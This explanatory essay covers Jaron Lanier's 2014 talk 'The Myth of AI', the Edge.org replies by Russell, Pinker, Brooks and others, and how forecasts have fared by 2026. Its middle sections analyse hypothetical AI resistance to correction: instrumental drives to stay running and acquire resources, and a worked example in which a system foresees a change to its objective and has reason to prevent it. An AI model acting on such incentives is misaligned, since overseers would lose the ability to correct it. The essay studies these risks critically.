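# Jaron Lanier's "The Myth of AI" and the Edge.org debate of 2014

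## Lanier's argument that AI is a myth

"The Myth of AI" is a talk by the American computer scientist Jaron Lanier, which the website Edge.org published on 14 November 2014. Edge's editor, John Brockman, publishes talks and essays by scientists and technologists and invites others to answer them in a forum called the Reality Club. According to Edge's *Q & A With Jaron Lanier* (2006), Lanier coined the term "virtual reality" in the early 1980s. He spoke as an insider, since he worked at Microsoft Research and had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its face-recognition work.

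A run of public warnings prompted the talk. The physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists had written in The Independent (*Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*) that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. In October Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, called AI "our biggest existential threat" (*Will the machines take over?*, The Christian Science Monitor). Musk had also recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that people would find it very hard to control a superintelligence, a machine far better than people at almost every intellectual task.

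In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) replied that the whole conversation rested on a mistake. He had been working towards this view for years. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) called AI a belief system more than a technology, and in *Digital Maoism*, Lanier (2006) complained that people who treat the Internet as an entity with something to say devalue the human beings behind it. Brockman asked for comments of up to 500 words on the 2014 talk, and eighteen people sent them.

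### The techniques and the story about them

Lanier starts by asking who counts as a person. The US Supreme Court had recently decided, as he puts it, that corporations are people. He sees companies such as Google and Amazon as essentially algorithms, with a few devices attached to connect them to customers. In his view, the legal tradition of treating companies as people and the technical tradition of treating programs as people therefore now support each other.

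Lanier is mainly concerned with the technical tradition. A rich and influential subculture of programmers has long believed that some algorithms are equivalent to people, and that machines will inevitably become smarter than people and take over from them. Some members welcome this prospect and others are horrified by it. Lanier places Hawking and Musk, both of whom he admires, in the second group. He thinks both groups accept what he calls the myth, the story that programs are becoming a superior form of life, and differ only in how they feel about it.

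Lanier finds pattern classifiers, deep learning networks and theorem provers interesting and useful, and says it would be ridiculous to tell anyone not to study them. Part of the problem is that "AI" means both a branch of engineering and an imagined creature. People who criticize the idea of the creature therefore seem to oppose the engineering, and engineering successes seem like progress toward building the creature.

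Against this background, Lanier claims that AI is probably a greater threat as "a fake thing" than it would be as a real one. By "fake" he means that people have laid religious thinking over a technical field, not that the programs fail to work or that a thinking machine is impossible. The blogger Rick Searle pointed out in *Is AI a Myth* (Utopia or Dystopia, 2014) that none of that autumn's prominent sceptics thought human-level machine intelligence impossible in theory, and that Lanier himself expected humanlike machines by around 2100. Lanier's argument is therefore about the programs of 2014 and how false ideas about them were already affecting research, people's judgment and their incomes.

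### Damage to research and to judgment

The most familiar damage is the AI winter, a period when funding and interest decline after AI has failed to meet inflated promises. In Lanier's account, someone promises a fully autonomous car when only a partly autonomous one is within reach, or a machine that can really converse when the available one can manage only a useful fragment of conversation. Disappointed funders then withdraw, start-ups fail, and careers end more or less at random, depending on when in the cycle people entered the field.

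He admits that this complaint is common. AI researchers were making it thirty years earlier. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a conference panel on the "deep unease" among experienced researchers that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. The encyclopedia article *AI winter* traces the term to a public debate at the 1984 meeting of the association that held the panel, and describes what followed. The market for Lisp machines, computers built to run the programming language that AI researchers favoured, collapsed in 1987, and the Strategic Computing Initiative, a US military programme, cancelled its new spending on AI in 1988. Lanier is therefore right that the cycle exists, but it is less clear that he is right about its cause. A company can oversell a self-driving car without anyone believing that the car is a higher form of life, and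 both of his own examples of overpromising are ordinary commercial overselling of this kind.

Brain science suffers from what Lanier calls "premature mystery reduction", or claiming to understand something before one does. Nobody knows how the brain represents most kinds of thought. Lanier fears that the computer world, which has so much money and prestige, is teaching young scientists to pretend otherwise. His example is the Human Brain Project, a large European programme that had upset some neuroscientists. He rejects as absurd the usual answer that knowledge is growing exponentially and will soon fill the gaps, because nobody can predict when that will happen without knowing how much remains to be learned.

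The machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan shared Lanier's view of the state of neuroscience. Utopia or Dystopia quotes him as saying that the field will need "decades or even hundreds of years" to understand the deep principles. But the traveller who does not know the distance cannot promise either a short journey or a long one. The comparison therefore counts against confidence that superintelligence is remote as much as against confident dates for its arrival.

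Lanier's complaint about recommendation systems is more original. He observed that people want to get along, so when a program tells them what they like or whom they should date, they tend to accept it. Netflix had few films available for streaming in 2014, and he thought its recommendations mainly distracted customers from the thin catalogue. He did not mind this much, because he saw it as ordinary showmanship, like a barker outside a theatre. He was more bothered that nobody can tell whether the recommendations are any good, even at Amazon, where the choice is wide.

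The reason lies in how such a system gets its data. It records what many people choose, finds correlations among the choices, and uses them to make suggestions to more people, whose choices are then added to the record. Suppose a bookshop's program shows a certain novel to everyone who buys a certain cookbook, and a tenth of them buy the novel. The sales figures now link the two books. Part of that link may come from a taste the buyers already had, and part comes from showing them the novel, but the figures alone are not enough to separate the two. If the program then recommends the novel more widely because of the link, the next sales figures are even harder to interpret.

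Lanier says that to measure taste, a recommendation system would need to observe people its own suggestions had never influenced. Otherwise, he argues, it measures which manipulations work. He extends the point to Google's advertising, Facebook's choice of what its users see, and dating apps. He expects the result to be "a rise of nonsense" more than a rise of evil.

Lanier overstates the case when he says there is no way to know. A company can withhold its recommendations from a random group of customers and compare what they buy with what everyone else buys, which gives a fair estimate of what the recommendations add. (Lanier did a crude version of this himself, by erasing his history on a site or keeping several identities there.) But the experiment cannot show how people who had never lived with such systems would behave, because the customers in the random group have spent years taking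 suggestions from the same company and from others. His objection is therefore weak against a single company willing to run the test, but much stronger against an economy in which nearly everyone has read, shopped and dated through recommendation systems for years.

### The translators

Lanier says one could dismiss the examples so far, since people also chose their partners foolishly before there were algorithms. But he takes the example of automatic translation seriously, because there people lose their livelihoods as a result of the myth.

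For about three decades researchers tried to write a compact program that could translate between two languages using a dictionary of each. They drew on the work of the linguist Noam Chomsky, which suggested that language has a small and elegant core. Lanier calls this a perfectly reasonable hypothesis, but nobody could make it work. In the 1990s researchers at IBM and elsewhere instead gathered a corpus, a large collection of documents with human translations. A program matched the phrases of a new document to phrases in the corpus and assembled their translations into a text. The result was neither artful nor reliably correct, but it was readable, which is often enough for a memo. Lanier considers such translation a great benefit to the world.

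The history of machine translation fits Lanier's main thesis well but fits his caution about brain science rather badly. Useful translation arrived without anyone working out how language works. The same might happen with other abilities, in which case ignorance about the brain would be a poor guide to how far off capable machines are.

Lanier wants people to notice where the ability of these services comes from. Companies present them as characters with names, such as Siri, Cortana and IBM's Deep Blue. Philosophers had prepared the public for this with thought experiments about a sealed box that understands language, asking why we should not call such a box a person. Lanier answers that the translation service, unlike the sealed box, depends on the work of millions of human translators. Because slang, current events and references change every day, the companies have to keep collecting new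 translations daily from people who are not paid and do not know that they are contributing. The service can look like a freestanding intelligence only if these people are ignored.

Meanwhile, Lanier says, translators' pay and prospects were in severe decline, as had happened earlier to recording musicians, photographers and investigative journalists, though he gives no figures. He calls translators "the opposite of a buggy whip" because translation programs still need their translations. The buggy whip is the standard comparison for such losses. Its makers lost their trade when cars, which didn't need whips, replaced carriages, and hardly anyone thinks society should have preserved it. Translation technology has instead changed how translators' work reaches customers, and the translators are no longer paid when it does.

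This is the best argument in the talk, but it depends on the factual premise that the programs continually need large numbers of new human examples. If a program could keep up with a language without them, translators would no longer be needed, like the whip makers. Whether the premise still holds for the AI of 2026 is a separate matter, as are the payment schemes Lanier later proposed.

Lanier answers the objection that people who supply the data are already paid in kind, through free search, free translation and cheap entertainment. He distinguishes between informal and formal economic benefits. Informal benefits exist only in real time, so a musician who lives from gig to gig earns nothing on a day when she is ill or has a sick child to look after. Formal benefits, such as employment, savings and property, carry over from good days to bad ones. He thinks that people invented them because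 human beings are fragile, and that they distinguish a city from a slum. Free translation is an informal benefit. It may save a translator some time this afternoon, but she cannot put it aside for her old age or borrow against it.

The reply is effective against the claim that free services are adequate wages. It does not show how much any one translator's examples are worth, and with millions of contributors, each share might be very small. At this stage, Lanier claims only that an economy cannot last if it relies more and more on big data while paying fewer and fewer of the people who supply it.

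### Killer drones and the actuator

Lanier only then turns to the question that Hawking and Musk had raised, whether AI might destroy civilisation. He answers with a thought experiment. Suppose somebody designs a small assassination drone that anyone can make cheaply on a 3-D printer. In one scenario, disaffected teenagers or terrorists print great numbers of them and start killing people at random, and there are too many drones to find them all. In the other, a self-directed program takes over the printers and does the same thing. Lanier asks whether it matters which of these happens.

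Lanier argues that the harm comes from the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world (here, the drone), rather than the algorithm. Given enough drones, a random process would do as much damage. He concludes that society has to work out how to stop people from doing harm with such devices. This is an uncomfortable political problem because any solution will involve some new social structure that "isn't perfect anarchy". He accuses the technology world of escaping into fantasies about autonomous algorithms to avoid this problem. He adds that no algorithm of the time was good enough to run such a drone attack anyway.

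Others were discussing the subject at the time. By Brockman's account, the *New York Times* reporter John Markoff arrived just as Lanier was leaving, and a few days later the paper ran Markoff's front-page article about weapons that choose their own targets.

The argument is useful as policy advice because it doesn't depend on a forecast. A measure that keeps killer drones out of circulation protects people whether the danger turns out to be teenagers, terrorists or programs. The argument is much weaker as a case that the program does not matter. Lanier stipulates that the teenagers and the algorithm do the same thing, so their intelligence makes no difference. But the warnings concerned a machine that could do what teenagers cannot. Hawking and his co-authors had imagined AI outwitting financial markets and manipulating political leaders, where there is no obvious device to ban, and they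 had written that the long-term question is whether anyone can control AI at all. Several of the eighteen replies bear on this difference between Lanier's scenario and the warnings.

### The parallel with religion

Lanier attributes all these errors to technical people recreating religion. They rejected it and tried to replace superstition with something more scientific, but produced new versions of the old superstitions.

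Lanier finds three main similarities between belief in AI and religion. The first is a threshold, or end of days, which believers often call the singularity, the supposed moment after which machine intelligence outruns human control or understanding. The second is a being beyond that threshold with supreme power over the world, which people may hope to influence and should regard with terrified awe. The third is an elite that profits. Lanier argues that religions have often taken power from ordinary people in the name of a god's needs, when the people were actually serving a priesthood. In the same way, translators and everyone else who contributes to the corpora now enrich whoever runs the largest computers, and the owners can say that this work is helping the AI. Lanier compares this to telling labourers that the pyramids are for a deity. He does not accuse anyone of bad faith, and says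 that he likes the people who have done well from cloud computing and is probably one of them.

The religious language Lanier describes is easy to find in the literature. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who gave the word "singularity" this use, forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. He even pictured a universe "filled with benevolent gods". Elon Musk's language was just as religious, judging by the headline of Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*.

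But a likeness to religion does not make a belief false. It may help explain why people hold the belief, why it grips them, and why they express it as they do, but whether a machine can become more capable than its makers depends on facts about machines. Nuclear warheads were real in the 1950s, yet fears of nuclear war also involved a sudden end of days, a power over all human life, and a small class of initiates who claimed to understand that power.

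Vinge's essay illustrates the difference between tone and argument. Its argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. This argument is open to several objections. Perhaps nobody can build the first such machine, or each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so that progress peters out. But removing the references to gods from Vinge's essay would make Good's reasoning neither stronger nor weaker. Vinge also described how his prediction could fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, progress in hardware would level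 off and no runaway would follow. He added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Lanier had attacked the argument on its merits in 2000. He wrote then that people had given no evidence of being able to write the software that would start such a process, that software was growing slower and more bloated as hardware improved, and that many problems take more than twice as long to solve when they double in size. These objections address Good's reasoning and can be tested against evidence. In 2014 he mostly left them aside and relied on the comparison to religion, which is a weaker argument. The main exception is his remark about the traveller who does not know the distance.

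The likeness to religion does have one legitimate use. Lanier says the usual train of thought about AI begins with a respected expert who is worried. If people in every age are prone to expect a last day and an all-powerful judge, then the fact that clever people now expect them is rather poor evidence that they are coming, and a listener should ask for their reasons. That is a fair reply to anyone who became afraid because Hawking and Musk were. It does not answer the reason Hawking and his co-authors gave, which was that no physical law prevents matter from being arranged to compute better than a human brain.

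Most of Lanier's claims about present harm survive the objection because they don't depend on the belief being false. The pyramid builders laboured for an elite whether or not their god existed. Whether or not a superintelligence arrives in 2100, the translators go unpaid and a recommendation system fails to distinguish users' taste from its own influence on them. Lanier's complaint that "AI" names two different things also stands, as does his advice to control dangerous devices. His claim that the fake thing is worse than the real one fails, because the comparison requires some estimate of how dangerous the real thing would be. His only basis for an estimate is the drone example, in which he assumes that the machine can do no more than a group of teenagers.

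## The replies: doubters of the danger and Stuart Russell's answer

Eighteen people answered Lanier in the Reality Club. They were the physicists Lee Smolin, Lawrence Krauss and Neil Gershenfeld; the biologists George Church and Stuart Kauffman; the psychologists Steven Pinker and Robert Provine; the economist Sendhil Mullainathan; the roboticist Rodney Brooks; the computer scientist Stuart Russell; the writers Kevin Kelly, George Dyson, Pamela McCorduck and Michael Shermer; and, from business and the arts, Peter Diamandis, Nathan Myhrvold, D.A. Wallach and Kai Krause.

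Several respondents thought Hawking and Musk were worrying needlessly. Some argued that intelligent machines would have no wish to rule, others that such machines were centuries away or that people would fix whatever went wrong. Russell, who teaches at Berkeley and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, joined the exchange late and disagreed. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) complained that many of the others had attacked the bad arguments for concern and ignored the good ones.

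Luke Muehlhauser made a similar complaint from outside the forum on 18 November 2014, in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*. He ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley group that published the rebuttal and that studies the risks of advanced AI. Some of the eighteen returned to the subject in 2015, when Edge asked its contributors about machines that think.

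### Moore's law and moonshine

Smolin was puzzled by the warnings because "all they seem to offer is a prediction based on Moore's law", the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kelly replied to Lanier in The Technium's *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*. He said that, for an article, he had asked AI researchers whether their systems were improving exponentially. They could point to exponential growth in inputs such as processors and data, but not in the resulting intelligence. He added that nobody had a general measure of intelligence, and that on narrow tests such as speech recognition the error rate was levelling off towards zero. Kelly concluded that progress was steady and that people had decades to adapt.

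Muehlhauser replied that neither MIRI nor Bostrom relied on an exponential curve, and that most branches of AI had no data to draw one from. He and Bostrom were very unsure when human-level AI would come, and on the whole they expected it later than leading AI scientists did. They wanted safety work to begin early because they thought it might take several decades.

Smolin had therefore answered an argument that some people did make, and that Russell also called unconvincing, but Bostrom's case did not depend on it. Kelly's evidence is weaker than he thought, because if nobody can measure intelligence, nobody can show whether it is doubling or growing slowly.

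Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, gave better reasons for expecting a long wait in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), dated three days before Lanier's talk appeared. He thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He wrote that the recent advances were real, but that they were in sorting inputs into classes. A program that can pick out pictures of cats does not know that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, cannot explain its answer, and has no desires.

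Brooks's main example was the Roomba. It finds its way around furniture, avoids stairs and circles over a patch of floor until the sound of dirt in its suction system dies down. It doesn't distinguish people from other obstacles and has no concept of a house. Brooks wrote that connecting a robot like this to a system with broad knowledge of the world was so hard that no one was really trying. He argued that faster computers would not be enough. Winged aircraft had flown for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch like a bird, which they did by working out the mathematics of stalling.

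All this supports the claim that the systems of 2014 were narrow, but not Brooks's figure of several hundred years. He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts did no better than laymen, and both tended to put the event 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks took this to mean that "no one knows, they just guess", which would apply to his own figure too.

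Russell disputed Brooks's estimate of centuries with an example from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, dismissed hopes of getting power from the transmutation of atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction in which neutrons would release the energy. Russell used Myhrvold's phrase "miracle of understanding" for the step that makes an impossible thing possible, and said that it may come within hours.

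The story shows that a confident denial from the best-placed expert can fail almost at once, but not that this denial would. Even here, more than five years passed between Szilard's idea, which came within a day, and his demonstration of the fission of uranium by neutrons in March 1939. Experts have also announced plenty of advances that nobody delivered. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, his answer to Edge's later question, listed nuclear-powered cars, underwater cities and colonies on Mars among them.

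Russell wrote that proof of a coming disaster was unnecessary and that a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" of one was enough. This is a low standard, and Pinker's warning that disaster scenarios are easy to imagine applies to it. Whether Russell met it depends on his next argument, which includes no dates.

### An objective with something left out

In the Reality Club, Pinker objected to the idea that a superintelligent machine would want power at all. In the passage that MIRI quotes, he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal comes from somewhere else: "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He argues that despots and serial killers exist because natural selection shaped the brains of a particular species of primate, and that people who expect robots to depose their masters are projecting "a parochial alpha-male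 psychology" onto machines that have no such history. Brooks assumed something similar when he wrote that a machine would need to intend harm before it could be evil towards people.

Russell replied that the danger came from the ability to make high-quality decisions, which AI researchers were trying to build, and required neither consciousness nor ill will. He defined a decision's quality as the expected utility of its outcome. The system scores each action's possible outcomes, weights the scores by probability, and picks the action with the highest average. A human designer presumably writes the utility function, the rule that assigns these scores, but it may not match human values because they are very hard to pin down.

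Russell argued that better decision-making does not fix a bad objective and can make its effects worse. Suppose an optimising system can affect *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. The system will often push the other variables to extreme values, because doing so does not hurt its performance on the objective and may improve it. If people care about one of those variables, the result can be terrible for them even though the system has done its task perfectly.

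A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a system has 10 units of effort to divide between output, *x*, and safety, *s*, so that *x* + *s* = 10. The designer scores it on *x* alone, so each unit moved from output to safety lowers the score by one. The system therefore picks *x* = 10 and *s* = 0, even without any aversion to safety.

Now suppose that people actually value *x* + 4√*s*, so the first units of safety matter a great deal and later ones matter less. Since *x* = 10 − *s*, the value is 10 − *s* + 4√*s*. Each further unit of safety reduces output by one unit and adds about 2/√*s* in value, so the gain equals the loss when √*s* = 2. A system with this score picks *s* = 4 and *x* = 6, for a value of 14. The choice with no safety has a value of 10 by this measure.

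The designer has to remember safety and also give it about the right weight. With a weight of 1 instead of 4, the score is *x* + √*s*, and the system picks *s* = 0.25 and *x* = 9.75, which is hardly safer than before.

Russell was careful to write "often". The system cuts safety to nothing here because safety and output compete for the same 10 units. If safety did not reduce output, the system would have no reason to cut it, though it would have no reason to protect it either. In practice, most things people care about require land, energy, time or money that a system could use for something else, so such competition is common. Russell compared the problem to the tales of King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice, in which someone gets exactly what he asked for and finds he did not want it.

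### Subgoals that serve almost any goal

Russell was also concerned that a sufficiently capable system, whatever its task, will prefer to stay in operation and to acquire physical and computing resources, because both help it succeed. Writers on the subject call these instrumental goals, meaning goals that are useful for almost any final goal, as money is useful to people who want very different things.

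The same calculation illustrates this when the system has *N* units to divide between output, *x*, and safety, *s*, where *N* is at least 4. If the designer scores it on output alone, its best score is *N*. If the designer scores it on *x* + 4√*s*, it still spends 4 units on safety, and its best score is *N* + 4. Either way, one more unit raises the best score by one, and the system scores nothing if somebody switches it off before it starts. Even a sensible balance between output and safety therefore leaves the system with an incentive to take more resources, unless the score also counts what other people lose when it does.

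In his rebuttal for MIRI, Muehlhauser gave the more dramatic example of a superhuman machine whose only aim is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It would do best by turning all available resources into computing equipment and removing anything that might interrupt it, including people, who can build bombs and rival machines. He quoted the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that such a machine neither loves nor hates you, but "you are made of atoms it can use for something else".

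Pinker and his critics agree that goals are separate from intelligence, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Muehlhauser welcomed Pinker's statement of it. Pinker inferred that a brilliant machine need not have the goal of dominating anyone. His critics accepted that domination need not be a goal in itself, but argued that it would be a good means to nearly any other goal. Pinker's point about testosterone and primates does not answer them, since the example of the pi machine does not assume that the machine has any ambition.

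Kelly had raised a related doubt in The Technium. People feared that an AI would rewrite itself so that outsiders could not alter it, and he could not see how this would benefit the AI. But suppose engineers plan to change the score in the example from *x* to *x* + 4√*s* tomorrow. After the change, the system will produce 6 units of output instead of 10. By today's score that is a loss of 4 units, so a system able to foresee the change would have a reason to prevent it. Muehlhauser quoted Bostrom's general point that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. He allowed an exception for a system that trusts whoever is making the change to do it better than the system could.

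A system may have a reason to resist without being able to. Kelly also argued that no sensible engineer would build a program that nobody could alter, and that making one nobody could hack would be an incredible achievement even for a team. Brooks's Roomba would clean more floor if nobody ever switched it off, but it does not know that people exist or that it has a switch, so it cannot try to stay on. Russell's claim covers only "sufficiently capable" systems and does not imply that such systems are near. The claim also best fits a system that tries to get as much of something as possible. A system that only had to fill ten boxes and then stop would gain much less from extra resources. Muehlhauser left the discussion of that objection to a chapter of Bostrom's book.

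### Correcting machines as they go wrong

Kelly's most practical argument was that bad AI decisions are an engineering problem. As far as he could tell, AIs had "not yet made a decision that its human creators have regretted". If they did, people would change the algorithms, as they fix any other faulty product. In his post for MIRI, Muehlhauser answered with the case of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated algorithms nearly bankrupted it faster than any human could react.

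The example refutes Kelly's sentence, if a trading program counts as AI, but it only partly weakens his argument. Knight's program did not resist anybody, and people could rewrite it, but only afterwards. Correcting mistakes as they appear works well when the mistakes are small enough to survive, whereas Russell was worried that a highly capable system could have an irreversible effect on humanity.

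Mullainathan thought people should worry first about machines that were not intelligent enough. He developed this view with the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg in *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2015), their answer to Edge's 2015 question. They described a program that had learned from millions of small consumer loans to choose applicants better than people could. But if a bank gave it the records of a few thousand complicated businesses, it would soon do badly, and nobody could say exactly where its competence ended. Nor could anyone tell a rejected applicant what to change next year. They concluded that the first worry should be putting machines in charge of decisions "that they don't have the intelligence to make".

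Their argument also counts against Kelly's position. Engineers who do not know why a program went wrong will struggle to repair it, even if the program is simple by Bostrom's standards and does nothing to stop them.

In 2015 Pinker defended Kelly's general approach and took up an argument he had not answered in 2014. The argument was that a system might be so good at one of its goals, such as commandeering energy, that it overrode another, such as human safety. Pinker replied that this could happen only if AI arrived faster than people could design precautions. He thought progress was slow enough to give them plenty of time to test and adjust each version. In his view, they would need the common sense that goes into designing food processors, table saws and cars, but no new moral philosophy.

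This is a much better reply to Russell than the point about alpha males, and it shifts the disagreement to speed and testing. Gradual progress helps, but the designer of a table saw does not have to allow for the saw planning ways around its guard. If instrumental goals appear only in very capable systems, tests on weaker ones may give engineers little practice with the problem before it becomes serious.

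Lanier proposed controlling the devices that do the damage, such as the killer drones in his example. Muehlhauser compared this to claiming that humans rule the planet because of their actuators rather than their superior intelligence. The comparison is a little unfair, since people needed hands as well as brains, and Brooks, according to Robohub, insisted that a dangerous AI would need dexterous hands or other tools. Even so, intelligence lets people invent new tools and use each other's. Russell added that a machine connected to the Internet would have access to billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure.

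### Value alignment

Russell wanted AI researchers to try to build intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". Value alignment means making a machine's goals match what people want. Researchers had always tried instead to improve decisions whatever the objective was, and companies were by then spending billions of dollars a year on this. Given the benefits of AI, Russell thought government restrictions on basic research would be both infeasible and misdirected.

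In the example, the task is to get from *x* to *x* + 4√*s* when nobody has written down the second formula. Russell thought researchers would have to work on this even for fairly unintelligent systems, because a household robot also has to avoid doing things its owners would hate. The work therefore has some value even if Brooks is right that the danger is centuries away. Russell's position is also close to Mullainathan's, although Russell began from machines that are too capable and Mullainathan from machines that are not capable enough.

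Russell compared alignment to containment in nuclear fusion. Fusion physicists treat holding the hot fuel in place as part of their work, not as an outside ethical concern, because a reactor that cannot do it is useless. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes Russell making the same comparison and expecting control and safety to become central to AI as the field matures.

The word "provably" is the weak point in Russell's answer, because mathematicians can prove only what somebody has stated exactly, and Russell himself wrote that human values are at best very difficult to pin down. A proof might establish that a machine maximises *x* + 4√*s*, but not that 4 is the right weight or that nothing else belongs in the formula. People also disagree about values, so a machine that matched one person's perfectly would fail to match somebody else's.

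McCorduck, who had followed AI for half a century, agreed with Bostrom in the 2014 reply that MIRI quotes with approval that the benefits and the perils were both real. She thought lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists would have to work out together, slowly and without a formula, what machines should do, whether in caring for frail old people or in choosing whom to kill on a battlefield. Their answers would be provisional. The main association of AI researchers had already held panels on these subjects for five years. McCorduck (2015), in *An Epochal Scientific, Technological, And Social—"Human"—Event*, also pointed to AI100, a Stanford project conceived by the AI scientist Eric Horvitz and his wife Mary and funded for a century. She expected no easy or final answers from it, and admitted at the end that people could fail.

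## How the claims about danger and progress have fared

### Cars, conversation and a famous proof

In 2014 Lanier gave two examples of what AI companies promise too early: a fully self-driving car and a machine that can hold a full conversation. Both now exist, though the car has some restrictions. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has carried paying passengers in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel since 2020 and later expanded to other cities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call self-driving cars safer than human drivers, although they are generally wary of grand claims about AI. These taxis keep to areas their operators have chosen, so companies have not yet delivered a car that can go anywhere a person can.

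Machine conversation has come further. In the recorded discussion *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (Future of Life Institute, 2020), Pinker complained that asking Siri or Google for music players without a camera brought up a list of players with notes on their cameras, and that asking for fast-food restaurants other than McDonald's brought up the nearest McDonald's. Two years later he debated the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about GPT-3, a text-generating program from OpenAI. In their exchange, published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker doubted that larger versions would avoid such blunders and observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief. Today's chatbots handle his test questions easily, and people use them for both jobs. Lanier was right that the promises of 2014 were premature, but by years rather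 than generations.

Brooks and Myhrvold had expected a much longer wait. Brooks dismissed worries about malevolent AI for the next few hundred years, and Myhrvold thought a "miracle of understanding" was still missing. The most striking evidence against them is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's AI, Claude. He released it on 20 November 2026, and Understanding AI reported it that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

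The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below any number *x*, and the hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than √*x*. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is within about 1.1 million of the true count. Mathematicians could check this for particular numbers by counting, but for 167 years nobody could prove it for all of them.

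Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), and a 76,000-line version followed within the week.

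Aaronson had written in 2022 that the world would know by the end of the decade whether language models could produce original proofs. Pinker replied that searching a thousand times faster hardly helps when the number of possible theories is astronomically large, because the quality of the search is what counts. He was right about that, but the quality of Claude's search was evidently good enough. Brooks's complaint that a program cannot explain its answer has also held up poorly, since a Lean proof justifies its conclusion more completely than most human experts do.

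Pinker also objected that laboratories, clinical trials and space probes produce data only as fast as the physical world allows. The proof doesn't address this objection, because a mathematician doesn't need such data. Brooks, too, was interested in the physical world, specifically in machines that move about among people. In *My Dated Predictions*, which he published on 1 January 2018 and has scored every New Year since, he gave 2048 as the date for a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog. A theorem about primes doesn't count against that date, but it does count against inferring from clumsy robots that machine reasoning must be centuries away.

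### Forecasts from the worried side

The people who were worried in 2014 also expected slower progress. In his post for MIRI, Muehlhauser cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Muehlhauser and Bostrom put more weight on the later years. Russell told Pinker in 2020 that he was more conservative than most experts, who expected something like superintelligence around the middle of the century. Russell was reasonably confident only that it would come by the century's end.

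The AI Futures Project, a small group that specialises in such predictions, gave much earlier dates in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By then, under their definition, a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human team in the world working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The middle of that range is 50%, a likelihood that the scientists in Muehlhauser's survey didn't expect AI to reach until 2050, even for a less demanding standard.

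Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR judged that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone (roughly 2 to the power of 0.8). They then extend recent trends in several ways and get dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from early 2027 to mid-2028.

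These forecasts deserve some caution. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, hardly changed the group's dates, and even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Forecasts that one report can shift so far in three months could shift back, and some of the trends rest on what AI companies' staff say about their own productivity. The forecasters warn of possible errors in the modelling, though they doubt that these would change the main conclusion.

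Nobody yet knows whether the 2027 date is right, but the sceptics' estimates of centuries now look badly wrong, and the worried side's dates were probably too late as well. If Muehlhauser was right in 2014 that safety needs several decades of preparation, the work will not be finished in time. Kelly's assurance that people had decades to adapt now looks weak.

Lanier's AI winter has not arrived either. The main index of chip stocks did lose a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026). Yet the Riemann proof appeared that November, and Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026). A winter in Lanier's sense begins when the technology disappoints, but investors can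 also lose money on technology that works if it costs more than customers will pay. A long market slump might still leave research short of funds.

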